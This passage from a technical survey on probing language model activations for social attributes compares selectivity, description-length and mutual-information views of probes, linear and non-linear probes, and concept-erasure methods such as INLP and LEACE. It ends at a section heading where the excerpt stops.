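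Selectivity can also show differences between representations that accuracy doesn't. A linear probe was 96.6% accurate on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% accurate on an untrained network that received the same word vectors, but its selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained network.

Selectivity rises when words are harder to identify from a layer, so Barez and colleagues make too strong a claim when they write that high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy fell substantially when a random model replaced the trained one, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. Control tasks are still in use, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

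Social attributes need a different control because their labels belong to people or whole texts, not to individual words. If a researcher gives each user a random label and tests on new users, every probe will score at about chance, and selectivity will provide no information beyond accuracy. The control labels must be assigned to something that appears in both the training and test texts. In a study that infers gender from first names, for instance, a researcher could give each name a random label and test on new texts with the same names. A probe that does almost as well on these labels as on the real ones may have memorized the names.

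### Counting the bits

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure how hard it is for a probe to reach its accuracy. They imagine a sender who has the activations and their labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. The description length is the number of bits the sender must transmit for the receiver to reconstruct every label.

Encoding a label takes −log₂ p bits if the probe gives it probability p. That is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.15 bits at 0.9. The receiver doesn't have the trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to describe the probe.

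The online code includes this cost indirectly. The sender transmits a first block of labels without using any probe, at log₂ K bits each for K classes. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. In the following invented example, two models have activations from which probes eventually predict gender equally well:

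| Labels sent | Model A, bits per label | Model A, bits | Model B, bits per label | Model B, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| Next 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.9 | 90 |
| Next 200 | 0.3 | 60 | 0.6 | 120 |
| Last 400 | 0.2 | 80 | 0.2 | 80 |
| All 800 | | 290 | | 390 |

The final probes are equally good, but model A's activations reveal the pattern after fewer examples, which makes its code 100 bits shorter.

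The variational code includes the complexity of the probe's weights directly in the code length. It treats each weight as a range of plausible values and measures how far training has moved that range from a distribution fixed in advance. A weight that can be imprecise adds little to the code length, and training removes hidden units that add more length than they save.

Voita and Titov reused the ELMo tasks with a larger MLP. On ELMo's initial word vectors, accuracy was higher for the control labels (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%). The online code was still shorter for the real labels (173 kilobits) than for the control labels (302 kilobits), which correctly indicated that the real task was easier. On the first layer above the word vectors, the variational method cut the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real task, but only to 272 and 260 for the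 control. Across ten probe designs, accuracy on the word vectors was higher for the control task in eight, while description length was shorter for the real task in all ten.

Lauscher and colleagues' check on writers' gender and age, mentioned earlier, used a measure of this kind. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) also applied the online code to demographic attributes, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes probes based on description length.

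The baseline also matters here when social attributes are unbalanced. Sending 1,000 yes-or-no labels at one bit each takes 1,000 bits. If 880 of them are the same, a code based only on the 88/12 split takes about 529 bits, so the labels compress almost twofold without using the activations.

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) point out in *Pareto Probing* that description length measured with the variational code also depends on the prior distribution over the probe's weights, and that researchers could choose a prior that favors the probes they like.

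### The case for the best available probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the premise that probes should be weak. In their view, a probe estimates the mutual information between an attribute T and an activation R, which is the uncertainty about T that knowing R removes:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about T before seeing the activation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. Nobody can compute H(T | R) exactly, but a probe's expected cross-entropy on new data is never below it. Subtracting that cross-entropy from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information.

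Suppose the attribute is a balanced binary gender label, so H(T) is 1 bit. If a linear probe has a cross-entropy of 0.6 bits, the activations contain at least 0.4 bits of information about gender. If an MLP probe has a cross-entropy of 0.45 bits, the activations contain at least 0.55 bits. Choosing the linear probe for its simplicity would mean reporting an estimate already known to be too low. On this view, asking whether a representation encodes structure or the probe has learned the task is a "false dichotomy", because a probe can learn the task only from information in the activations.

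They also question why selectivity should penalize memorization, which is part of knowing a language. The best solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns each word's tag from the training data and guesses the most common tag for new words. It is not obvious that failing to learn this table makes a probe better.

Their argument has an awkward consequence, however. The data-processing inequality says that processing cannot add information, so for any function c,

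I(T; R) ≥ I(T; c(R))

A model computes its activations from the text, so they cannot contain more information about a user's gender than the text does. If different texts always produce different activations, someone could in principle recover the text from them, so the activations contain exactly as much information as the text, whether or not the model has been trained. A perfect probe would therefore measure how much the text reveals about the attribute, and nothing specific to the model. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and say that searching for syntax in such representations is nonsensical under their definition.

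Their experiments show how far real probes are from this ideal. They trained 50 MLPs for each estimate and compared multilingual BERT, a model that represents words in context, with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector. For parts of speech, BERT had the higher estimate in only five of eleven languages. In Basque, its estimate was lower by 2% of the total uncertainty. In theory it can't be lower, since BERT's activations also identify the word, so the probes had not learned to extract everything from the available data.

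One reply is that a probe should measure how easily information can be extracted. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this interpretation and recommend it for future work, but they knew of almost no attempt to define ease of extraction. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines it by restricting predictors to a chosen family. Usable information is how much the best predictor in that family improves when it can see the activation. For example, an encrypted message has high mutual information with the sender's plans but is useless to someone who cannot decrypt it. Decryption creates usable information, so the data-processing inequality does not hold for usable information. A language model's layers can likewise make an attribute easier for a linear probe to predict without adding information that was not in the text.

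This seems to me the better account of what researchers want to learn when they probe a language model rather than study texts. It leaves open which family of probes to choose, and always choosing the simplest doesn't work. *Pareto Probing* reports that if only simplicity counts, the best representation for tagging parts of speech is a plain list that marks which word is present. It recommends reporting accuracy across a range of complexities and comparing the probes for which no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, argue that the choice should depend on the research goal and that studies should state that goal.

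### What the rest of the model can read

A probe meant to show what information the model could use should resemble the parts of the model that receive the activation. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) proposes giving the probe the same architecture as the receiving component.

This is a strong reason to use linear probes on transformers. Attention heads and the hidden units in MLP layers both start by computing weighted sums of the rescaled activation's values. A linearly encoded attribute is therefore directly available to the next component. At the end of the model, a linear map and a softmax turn the last activation into probabilities for the next token, which is the same form as a multi-class linear probe.

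But a transformer layer does more than take a weighted sum. Its MLP can solve the XOR example, as an MLP probe can, and write the colleague's gender to the residual stream for later layers. So an attribute that a linear probe misses at layer 10 may still affect the output through layer 11. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues also repeat an older objection, that there is little reason to expect information to be linearly separable because training rarely rewards a model for making it so.

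I would therefore interpret a linear probe as a test of what the next component can pick out in one step, and a small MLP probe as a test of what a layer could compute from the activation. A very large MLP may compute more than the remaining layers do.

### Choosing a non-linear family on principle

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, try to derive the family of probes from a symmetry. They prove, under standard assumptions, that if two models give the same scores to every possible next token on every input, their final activations can differ only by an affine map, which multiplies the activation by an invertible matrix and adds a constant vector. Such a map may rotate, stretch and shift the activations without changing what the model does, so it should not change what a family of probes can find.

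They add that the probes should be shallow, meaning that every probe is a weighted sum of the same finite set of functions. The only families of scores that meet both conditions are the polynomials up to some degree. Degree 1 gives linear probes, and degree 2 adds squares and products of pairs of values. In the XOR example, the product h₁h₂ is +1 for female colleagues and −1 for male ones, so a degree-2 probe needs only that one term.

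The conditions rule out several popular probes. A decision tree splits on individual values, which change when the activations are rotated. An MLP with a fixed number of hidden units can represent the same function after this change of coordinates, but the sum of two such MLPs can require twice as many units, so MLPs of a fixed size don't form a family of the required kind.

A full degree-2 probe on 4,096 values has about 8.4 million coefficients. Lee and Kondor therefore also use a restricted version, which multiplies two weighted sums and adds a linear part:

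score = α(v₁·h + b₁)(v₂·h + b₂) + linear part

In a synthetic XOR test with 64 values per activation, a linear probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.501 and a full degree-2 probe had 1.000. In a more realistic test on three Pythia models, probes had to detect whether a subject and a verb agree in number, which depends on whether two features match. The probes received 60 scores from simpler linear probes on the two words. On the largest model, the AUC-ROC was 0.755 for a linear probe, 0.872 for the full degree-2 probe and 0.955 for the restricted one. The full probe fitted the training data almost perfectly but generalized less well than the restricted one, which shows that a probe family chosen on principle can still have too much capacity.

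The proof applies only to the final layer. Probes often detect social attributes best in a model's middle layers, where two models with identical outputs may differ in more complicated ways. Lee and Kondor acknowledge that other symmetries in those layers could justify other families of probes. For now, the restricted degree-2 probe is a sensible next step after a linear one when an attribute may depend on a match between two features.

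### When the label creates the curve

Othello-GPT shows that how researchers label the data can determine whether they need a non-linear probe. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained this small transformer on lists of moves in Othello, a board game in which players capture discs by turning them over to their own color. The model learned to predict legal moves without seeing a board. The researchers then trained probes to recover whether each square was black, white or empty.

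Linear probes misclassified at least 20.4% of squares, while an MLP with one hidden layer misclassified as few as 1.7%. The MLP's error stayed above 25% on an untrained copy of the model. This suggests that the probe had not learned to work out the board from the moves by itself, so training must have made the board much easier to extract. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board non-linearly.

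Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed only the labels. They labeled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of as black or white. This sharply raised linear accuracy, to as much as 99.6%, slightly above the MLP's best result on the original labels. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same figures for the new labels.

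The reason is the XOR pattern, in which a disc is black if it is mine and black is about to move, or yours and white is about to move. Nanda explains in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that the model predicts moves for both sides, so whose disc it is matters more than its color. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations also changed the predicted moves to fit the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the intervention to 0.10, about as low as with the earlier non-linear method.

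Garg later compared linear probes for both codings with a baseline built from simple features that record who placed each disc but ignore captures. When squares were labelled black, white or empty, the probe's accuracy was 0.74, below the baseline's 0.80. When they were labelled mine, theirs or empty, the probe reached 0.99 and the baseline 0.81. Only the second result is evidence that the model tracks captures, and it is strong evidence.

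Similarly, suppose a model encodes age along a straight line, from young to old. A binary linear probe for "between 35 and 50" would do badly, because people outside that range lie on both sides of it. An MLP would succeed, and so would a linear probe with three classes (younger, middle and older). The apparent non-linearity would come from putting younger and older people in one class. Trying several ways of coding the labels carries the same risk as trying several layers, so it also requires separate test data.

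## Linear and non-linear probes compared on the same data

An attribute can in principle need a non-linear probe, so researchers test whether social attributes do by training both kinds of probe on the same activations and labels. In the few comparisons on social attributes so far, the linear probe usually does as well as the non-linear one or slightly better. The clearest exception, where the non-linear probe did better, comes from a much larger dataset than the ones where it gained nothing.

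### Eight datasets, two probes

Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer made the broadest comparison in *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models* (2026). They tested open models from families such as BERT, DeBERTa, Llama and Pythia, with two to four sizes per family and up to 7 billion parameters. They also tested OpenAI's embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers. For the open models, they averaged the last layer's activations over all tokens. Their probes were a single linear layer and an MLP with one hidden layer, and each gave a separate yes-or-no answer for every identity group in the dataset. The ranges below are across model families.

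| Dataset | What the labels mark | Linear probe, PR-AUC | MLP minus linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIOS | Gender of the person in a biography, from pronouns | 0.97 to 1.00 | 0.00 |
| WinoQueer | LGBTQ+ groups in stereotypical statements | 0.99 to 1.00 | −0.02 to 0.00 |
| StereoSet | Groups in stereotypical statements | 0.54 to 0.99 | −0.04 to +0.06 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Groups in stereotypical statements | 0.24 to 0.80 | −0.15 to +0.03 |
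| TwitterAAE | African American English in tweets | 0.50 to 0.94 | 0.00 to +0.10 |
| Jigsaw | Every identity group that a comment mentions | 0.16 to 0.60 | −0.02 to +0.09 |
| ImplicitHate | Groups that hate speech targets | 0.11 to 0.23 | −0.03 to +0.01 |
| SBIC | Groups that hate speech targets | 0.08 to 0.31 | −0.05 to +0.02 |

Schröder and colleagues paired each MLP score with the linear score for the same model, dataset and group. The linear probe scored higher overall (p < 0.01), but Cohen's d, the average difference divided by the standard deviation, was only 0.079. If they computed d from the paired differences, and those differences were normally distributed, the linear probe would score higher in about 53% of pairs. A difference this small needs many pairs to reach significance, about 4,000 on the same assumption. Many pairs share texts or models, so they are not independent, and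 the p-value overstates the certainty.

The linear probe was already almost perfect on BIOS and WinoQueer, which left the MLP little room to improve. On the other datasets, the MLP did significantly better on Jigsaw (d = 0.47) and TwitterAAE (d = 0.55), and the linear probe did significantly better on CrowS-Pairs (d = 0.35) and SBIC (d = 0.10). The d values depend on both the size and the consistency of the differences. Across model families, the MLP led by an average of only about 0.02 on Jigsaw and trailed by about 0.05 on CrowS-Pairs. On TwitterAAE it gained 0.01 or less in five of the six families with results, and 0.10 in the sixth.

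Which probe did better also depended on the model, but with no clear pattern. The linear probe did better on BERT, RoBERTa and OpenAI's text-embedding-3, while the MLP did better on all the DeBERTa models. The MLP also did better on Llama-3.2-1B, Pythia-410m and the large XLNet, but not consistently on other models from the same families. If an architecture led models to encode identity groups non-linearly, the MLP should do better across that architecture's sizes.

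### Do the MLP's gains carry over to other datasets?

The MLP may do better on Jigsaw because models encode some groups in a way that a linear probe cannot capture, or because the MLP has learned the habits of Jigsaw's annotators, such as how they treated borderline comments. Schröder and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by training probes on one dataset and testing them on the others. The MLP's advantage should carry over if it comes from the encoding, but shrink or turn into a loss if it comes from annotators' habits.

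The comparison included only models for which the MLP had looked promising: Pythia, XLNet, DeBERTa and Llama, plus DeepSeek and RoBERTa, where it had shown benefits on Jigsaw. Even so, the linear probe often scored higher on new texts from the training dataset, as would be expected if some of the MLP's earlier wins were due to chance. The table gives the MLP's PR-AUC minus the linear probe's for the two most informative training sets.

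| Test set | Trained on Jigsaw, mean of models | Trained on SBIC, mean of models | Trained on Jigsaw, Llama-3.2-1B | Trained on SBIC, Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw | +0.116 | −0.059 | +0.184 | +0.162 |
| SBIC | +0.050 | −0.056 | +0.112 | +0.091 |
| ImplicitHate | +0.039 | −0.144 | +0.062 | −0.024 |
| CrowS-Pairs | +0.070 | −0.056 | +0.143 | +0.099 |
| StereoSet | +0.052 | −0.089 | +0.114 | +0.176 |
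| WinoQueer | +0.060 | −0.080 | +0.265 | +0.117 |
| BIOS | +0.044 | +0.005 | +0.013 | +0.228 |

An MLP trained on Jigsaw also outperformed the linear probe on all six other datasets. Jigsaw's size is a likelier explanation than its annotators' habits, because it has 10 to 20 times as many training texts as SBIC or ImplicitHate, and an MLP has more weights to fit. Training on SBIC or ImplicitHate gave the MLP no advantage, although both also contain real-world text with difficult labels. Retraining on a random tenth of Jigsaw would test this explanation, but Schröder and colleagues don't report doing so.

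Training on SBIC had the opposite effect. The MLP fell behind on six of the seven test sets, and its worst result was on ImplicitHate. That dataset's labels also mark the targets of hate speech, so this should have been one of the easier transfers, and the MLP had probably learned something peculiar to SBIC. Schröder and colleagues suspect that SBIC's labels are inconsistent or follow very specific patterns, partly because scores varied most between models after training on SBIC.

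The exception is Llama-3.2-1B, whose MLP beat the linear probe on SBIC and did much better when transferred from SBIC to BIOS and from Jigsaw to WinoQueer. Linear probes trained on BIOS or WinoQueer itself score about 1.00 with Llama models, so a flat boundary is enough within each of those datasets, and the MLP's gains don't show that the model encodes gender or sexual orientation non-linearly. The MLP learned a boundary that carried over better from one kind of text to another. The linear layer may also have trained badly on this model's activations, since training problems were common in the study.

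### With little data, the simpler probe wins

Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, controlled the amount of evidence exactly. They wrote pairs of template sentences that differ only in a marker of gender, race, religion or age, such as "man" and "woman" or "young" and "elderly". They mixed in neutral sentences that name no group and gave these random labels. They probed BERT-base, Qwen2.5-7B and four sizes of GPT-2.

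When every sentence had a marker, linear probes had an AUC-ROC of 1.000 for every model and attribute. When only 30% did, scores fell to between 0.67 and 0.73 with 300 sentences. Most of this fall is unavoidable. AUC-ROC compares a random sentence from each group, and a perfect probe ranks the two correctly if at least one has a marker. If both are neutral, it can only guess. With a share α of marked sentences, and markers that are easy to tell apart, the best possible score is therefore

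maximum AUC-ROC = 1 − (1 − α)² / 2

which is 0.755 for α = 0.3. The limit applies to any probe, because no classifier can predict random labels.

Hai and Li then compared the linear probe with an MLP and a radial basis function kernel probe, using 300 sentences and marker shares of 10%, 30% and 100%, for a total of 72 combinations of model, attribute and share. The median difference from the linear probe was −0.015 for the MLP and −0.068 for the kernel probe. The MLP outscored the linear probe by more than 0.005 in four combinations, three of them on BERT-base, and the kernel probe did so in none. The linear probe detected the attribute in 69 combinations, the MLP in 53 and the kernel probe in 46.

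The result is better evidence about small samples than about how models encode social attributes, because every label came from an explicit word or a coin toss, and a third of the combinations left no room for improvement. But 300 texts is a realistic size for an audit, and with that few, the MLP's flexibility mostly helped it fit noise.

*How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) reports that linear and MLP probes differed by less than one percentage point on average at identifying which of five languages a text was in. This is easier than distinguishing dialects of one language. Garg predicted role-played users' attributes from counts of short word and character sequences, without a language model, and a linear decoder did better than non-linear ones every time. A linear probe can therefore outperform a non-linear one because of the texts and the sample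 size, regardless of how the model processes the texts.

### The last layer, failed runs and uneven labels

Schröder and colleagues tested only the last layer, which may be a poor layer for detecting social attributes. On TwitterAAE, probes on OpenAI's text-embedding-3 did no better than guessing, although these embeddings generally gave the best results on the other datasets. Schröder and colleagues suggest that the last layer of some models may not retain information about dialect.

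Other studies disagree about how much the last layer loses:

- In GPT-2 Small and BERT-base, Hai and Li never found the last layer to be the best when only some sentences had markers. Choosing the best layer instead raised AUC-ROC by 0.009 to 0.060, and in five of eight cases that was layer 1 or 2.
- In Llama-3.2-3B, Van Koevering and Field's probe for the gender of a name peaked at layer 5 of 28, like their probe for writing style.
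- For real conversations, Neplenbroek and colleagues report that their probes beat simple baselines in some of the later layers.
- Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, measured description length on the biographies behind BIOS. In BERT, RoBERTa and Jina's embedding model, gender was easiest to extract from the final layer. The signal first weakened, falling below that of a network with random weights, and then recovered.

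So the last layer was a reasonable choice for gender in biographies, but perhaps not for dialect or for isolated words. An attribute could be encoded linearly at layer 5 but mixed non-linearly with other features at the last layer, in which case an MLP's gain over a linear probe at the last layer would be little evidence about the rest of the model.

A second weakness is missing results. Training sometimes failed to converge, and after several attempts the success rate was between 81% and 100%, depending on the model. Most failures were on TwitterAAE, WinoQueer and the hate-speech datasets. The MLP's largest advantage on any dataset (d = 0.55, on TwitterAAE) is therefore based only on the models whose probes trained successfully, and those models may not be typical.

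The labels also mean different things. Jigsaw marks every mention of a group, while SBIC marks only targets of hate speech, so a friendly comment about Muslims is a positive example only in Jigsaw. A probe that detects mentions perfectly can therefore still transfer badly between the two. Most of the labels describe people mentioned in the text. Only TwitterAAE's labels describe how the writer writes, and none of the datasets has labels for the user of a chatbot.

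### A language model as the probe

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at the research lab Transluce tried a far more powerful non-linear probe on chatbot users. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, they trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions about another copy's activations. They give this decoder a row of placeholder tokens, replace the placeholders' activations with the other copy's activations from a user's message, and ask what that copy has inferred about the user's gender or age. Because the questions are in ordinary language, one decoder can handle many attributes, including some it wasn't trained on.

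The training labels come from what Choi and colleagues call revealed beliefs. They start with an instruction that reveals an attribute, such as that the user is a mother of two, and add a question whose answer depends on it, such as what to wear to a friend's wedding. If the model recommends a dress, a second language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judges that the first model assumed the user is a woman. Choi and colleagues keep the example only if the assumption matches the instruction and is stronger than without the instruction. The decoder receives activations only from the user's question, so it cannot read the instruction directly.

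A probe that accurately reads a model's beliefs about users can score poorly against the facts, and vice versa. Suppose a model guesses the gender of 100 users and gets 65 right. A probe that reads those guesses perfectly will match the users' true gender only 65% of the time, and a probe that recovers the true gender perfectly will match the model's guesses only 65% of the time. Predicting how the model will treat a user requires the first probe, because a woman whom the model takes for a man will get advice meant for a man.

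To find revealed beliefs in PRISM's real conversations, Choi and colleagues asked the model to write a Wikipedia information box and an obituary about the user. They kept a conversation only if both implied the same gender. The decoder matched that implied gender in 73% of cases and the user's true gender in 61%. When asked outright, the model gave the true gender in 56%. A linear probe trained on users' true genders, as such probes usually are, matched the implied gender less often than the decoder did.

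This doesn't establish that the model encodes its belief non-linearly, because the two probes differed in more than their shape:

- **Input:** the decoder read the user's whole last message, while the linear probe got the middle layer's activations for the last five tokens before the reply. These are the same formatting tokens in every conversation.
- **Labels:** the decoder learned from revealed beliefs and the linear probe from true genders, so part of the decoder's lead may come from its labels.
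- **Training texts:** this difference favored the linear probe, which trained on PRISM conversations, while the decoder trained on synthetic ones.

A more basic worry is that the decoder, which started as a copy of the model it reads, may recover the user's words from the activations and make the same stereotyped guess itself. Choi and colleagues have some evidence against this. They found sets of 8 to 26 neurons that pushed the model toward treating a user as French, Indian or South Korean. When they increased these neurons' activations without changing the text, the decoder's answers shifted roughly in step with the model's, although the decoder had never been trained on such changes.

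A different test shows that a decoder can read a belief accurately without giving much control over it. Choi and colleagues adjusted the activations step by step until the decoder predicted a different attribute, then checked whether the model's answers had changed too. With a decoder that reads every layer, they usually had. A decoder that reads only a middle layer was about as accurate, and its prediction also changed, but the model's behavior changed much less.

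The revealed beliefs depend on how the question is asked. When Choi and colleagues asked for a story about the user instead of an obituary, the main character was almost always female. They found no sufficiently neutral questions for attributes other than gender, or for the larger Llama 3.1 70B, so they had to use true labels there. On the larger model, the decoder found the true gender in 47% of cases, while asking the model directly succeeded in 26% or 6%, depending on the format. A follow-up, *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), trains the system to predict a model's behavior from a compressed version of its activations.

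### Two ways to find a persona

Researchers can also compare probes by how well their directions steer a model. Malik and ElSherief (2026), in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, gave Llama 3 8B 350 math problems with and without an instruction to adopt a persona, such as an assistant that uses emoji. They trained a logistic probe to tell the two versions apart, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and continued until accuracy was about to fall to chance. This took 18 to 23 rounds at layer 20. The removed directions together form the persona subspace, and the researchers change how strongly the persona shows by rescaling that part of each activation:

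new activation = remainder + β × persona part

A β of 1 leaves the model unchanged, a larger value should strengthen the persona, and a smaller one should weaken it.

They then repeated the extraction with an MLP in place of the logistic probe. Both versions gave a similar range of control, except that the MLP version was about 50% better at strengthening the "Chinese" persona. This is weak evidence about social attributes, because the Chinese persona is an instruction to answer only in Chinese, and most of the others concern emoji, capital letters, refusals or a frustrated tone. Both versions also end in a linear projection, so the test compares two ways of choosing directions. Non-linear probes could still detect the personas after the linear directions were removed, but this test doesn't measure how much a persona depends on non-linear structure.

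### When a non-linear gain deserves belief

A higher score for the MLP is evidence of a non-linear encoding only if the linear probe was trained to convergence with its own choice of layer and regularization. Where Hai and Li's formula applies, it can be used to check how far the linear probe is from the best possible score. On BERT-base, where most of the MLP's gains occurred, the linear probe was further from that score than on any other model. The labels should also be checked, because they can make a linear encoding look non-linear, as they did with Othello-GPT.

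Probing experiments can easily produce false positives. Hai and Li tested their statistics by running their whole procedure on noise. When they treated five reshuffles of the same data as independent experiments, they found an effect 22% to 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Even a more careful test, repeated across 24 combinations, produced at least one false positive 83% to 95% of the time. They were testing whether probes beat chance, but comparisons between two probes have the same problem. A significant gain on one model in one family, like Pythia-410m's, is therefore weak evidence until someone repeats it on new texts.

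*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) compares the two kinds of probe using control labels, which are assigned arbitrarily. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the control labels, and the linear separability gap is the MLP's selectivity minus the linear probe's. If switching from a linear probe to an MLP raises accuracy from 80% to 84% on the real labels but from 55% to 65% on the control labels, the gap is −6 points, and the extra 4 points on the real labels could come from memorization. The study measured this gap for properties of words, not social attributes.

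The gain should also hold on other datasets, as it did when Schröder and colleagues trained on Jigsaw. Their result is the most credible, since it held on six other datasets and the amount of training data could plausibly explain it. But they tested only the last layer, used models chosen partly because the MLP had already done well on them, and had no control labels. The result is a good reason to try an MLP on large datasets, but someone would need to repeat it across layers before it could support the claim that models encode identity groups non-linearly.

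## What non-linear probes find after the linear signal is removed

Linear probes already predict gender in biographies almost perfectly, so comparing them with an MLP can't show whether the same activations also contain non-linear traces of gender. Researchers can look for these by first changing the activations so that linear probes fail (concept erasure), then training a non-linear probe on the result. If the non-linear probe still predicts the attribute, the erasure has left information behind. Most of this research aims at fairness or privacy, so it focuses more on how well a method hides an attribute than on how the model encoded it.

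### Early attempts at removal

In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues tried to remove gender from word vectors. They found the main direction among differences such as "he" minus "she" and removed it from words that should be neutral. Gonen and Goldberg examined two such debiasing methods in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) and concluded that the methods mostly hid the gender information. The distances between supposedly neutral words still reflected it, and a classifier could recover it. A word like "nurse" can lose its component along "he" minus "she" and still be close to other words that people associate with women.

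Adversarial training tries to stop a network from encoding the attribute as it learns. A small classifier, called the adversary, learns to predict the attribute from the network's activations, while the network learns to make it fail. Yanai Elazar and Yoav Goldberg tested this approach in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018). According to the summary in *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020), new classifiers with the same architecture as the adversary could often still extract the attribute even when it seemed protected. The network had probably learned to defeat one particular adversary without removing the information.

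### Removing one probe after another

Ravfogel and colleagues proposed iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe with weights w to predict the attribute.
2. Remove the component along w from every activation: new h = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w. The old probe now gives every text the same score.
3. Train a new probe on the changed activations and repeat, until no linear probe does better than guessing the most common class.

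Malik and ElSherief's persona subspaces, described earlier, came from the same procedure.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe vectors for the 7,500 most male-associated words, the 7,500 most female-associated words and 7,500 neutral words. A linear classifier separated the two genders with 100% accuracy before INLP and 49.3% after 35 rounds. An MLP with one hidden layer still reached 85.0% after INLP.

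This result clearly shows that linear erasure can leave much of an attribute recoverable. It is weaker evidence about language models, because GloVe vectors don't depend on context. The labels were also unusual, since they came from each word's position along the "he" minus "she" direction. This guaranteed a perfect linear boundary, and the MLP only had to infer from a word's other properties which end of that direction it came from.

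### Erasing in a single step

The six texts used earlier to compare two linear probes show why INLP can remove too much. Gender affects only the first value of each activation, while formality shifts both values.

| Writer and style | Original | INLP, one round | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, informal | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0, −2) | (−2, −2) |
| Woman, neutral | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
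| Woman, formal | (3, 2) | (2.5, 2.5) | (0, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Man, informal | (−3, −2) | (−2.5, −2.5) | (0, −2) | (−2, −2) |
| Man, neutral | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Man, formal | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 2) | (2, 2) |

The first logistic probe has the direction (2, −2). Removing it leaves the women with an average of (0.5, 0.5) and the men with (−0.5, −0.5), so a second probe still classifies four of the six texts correctly. Removing the second probe's direction as well deletes everything, including formality.

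Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender in word vectors spans dozens to hundreds of directions. The example suggests that the many rounds may partly reflect how INLP chooses its directions. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) supports this. It reports that mean projection, a single step that removes only the difference between the group averages, hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbors. INLP scored better on a test of biased word associations, but most of its effects appeared after linear classifiers could no longer detect gender.

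R-LACE, which Shauli Ravfogel and others introduced in 2022, chooses the directions by alternating between two steps. One step trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute as well as possible after a projection has removed a fixed number of directions. The other adjusts the projection to make the classifier less accurate. The steps repeat until neither brings much improvement. To allow gradual adjustments, R-LACE uses matrices that lie between true projections, then rounds the final matrix to a true projection.

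*LEACE* (2023) replaces the contest with a formula. For an attribute with two groups, it simplifies to

new h = h − [v·(h − μ) / v·δ] δ, with v = Σ⁻¹δ

Here μ is the average activation, δ is the difference between the two group averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix of all the activations. The formula combines the two directions that are alternatives in linear probing. It estimates the attribute along v, the direction of linear discriminant analysis, then subtracts that estimate along δ. In the six texts, v is (2, −2) and δ is (2, 0). After the subtraction, women and men who write in the same style have identical activations, and the differences in formality remain.

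LEACE works the same way with more than two groups but needs more directions. It centers the activations, rescales them so that all directions have equal variance (whitening), isolates the part that correlates with the attribute, reverses the rescaling and subtracts the result. Among methods that apply a matrix and add a constant, LEACE achieves linear guardedness with the smallest average squared change. In the example, that change is 1 for LEACE and 3.67 for mean projection.

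### Why equal averages defeat a linear probe

LEACE can use a formula because of a theorem about linear guardedness. An attribute is linearly guarded when no linear predictor of it has a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss, including the cross-entropy of logistic regression. *LEACE* proves that this holds exactly when every group has the same mean activation, or equivalently, when no value in the activation covaries with the label.

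One half of the proof uses convexity. For a convex loss, a probe's average loss over a group is at least its loss on the group's average activation. If all groups share the same average, always guessing the probe's score for that average does at least as well as the probe itself.

Conversely, if the class means differ, a linear probe can always beat the best constant guess. That guess corresponds to a probe with all weights at zero, where the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the weights is minus the covariance between the activation and the label. Unequal means make this covariance nonzero, so some small change in the weights lowers the cross-entropy.

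The guarantee holds only for the data used to compute the averages. On new texts the averages will differ slightly, so a linear probe may do slightly better than chance. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a strong signal, the squared size of this leftover difference, measured after whitening, grows with the number of values per activation and shrinks with the number of texts.

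### Same mean, different spread

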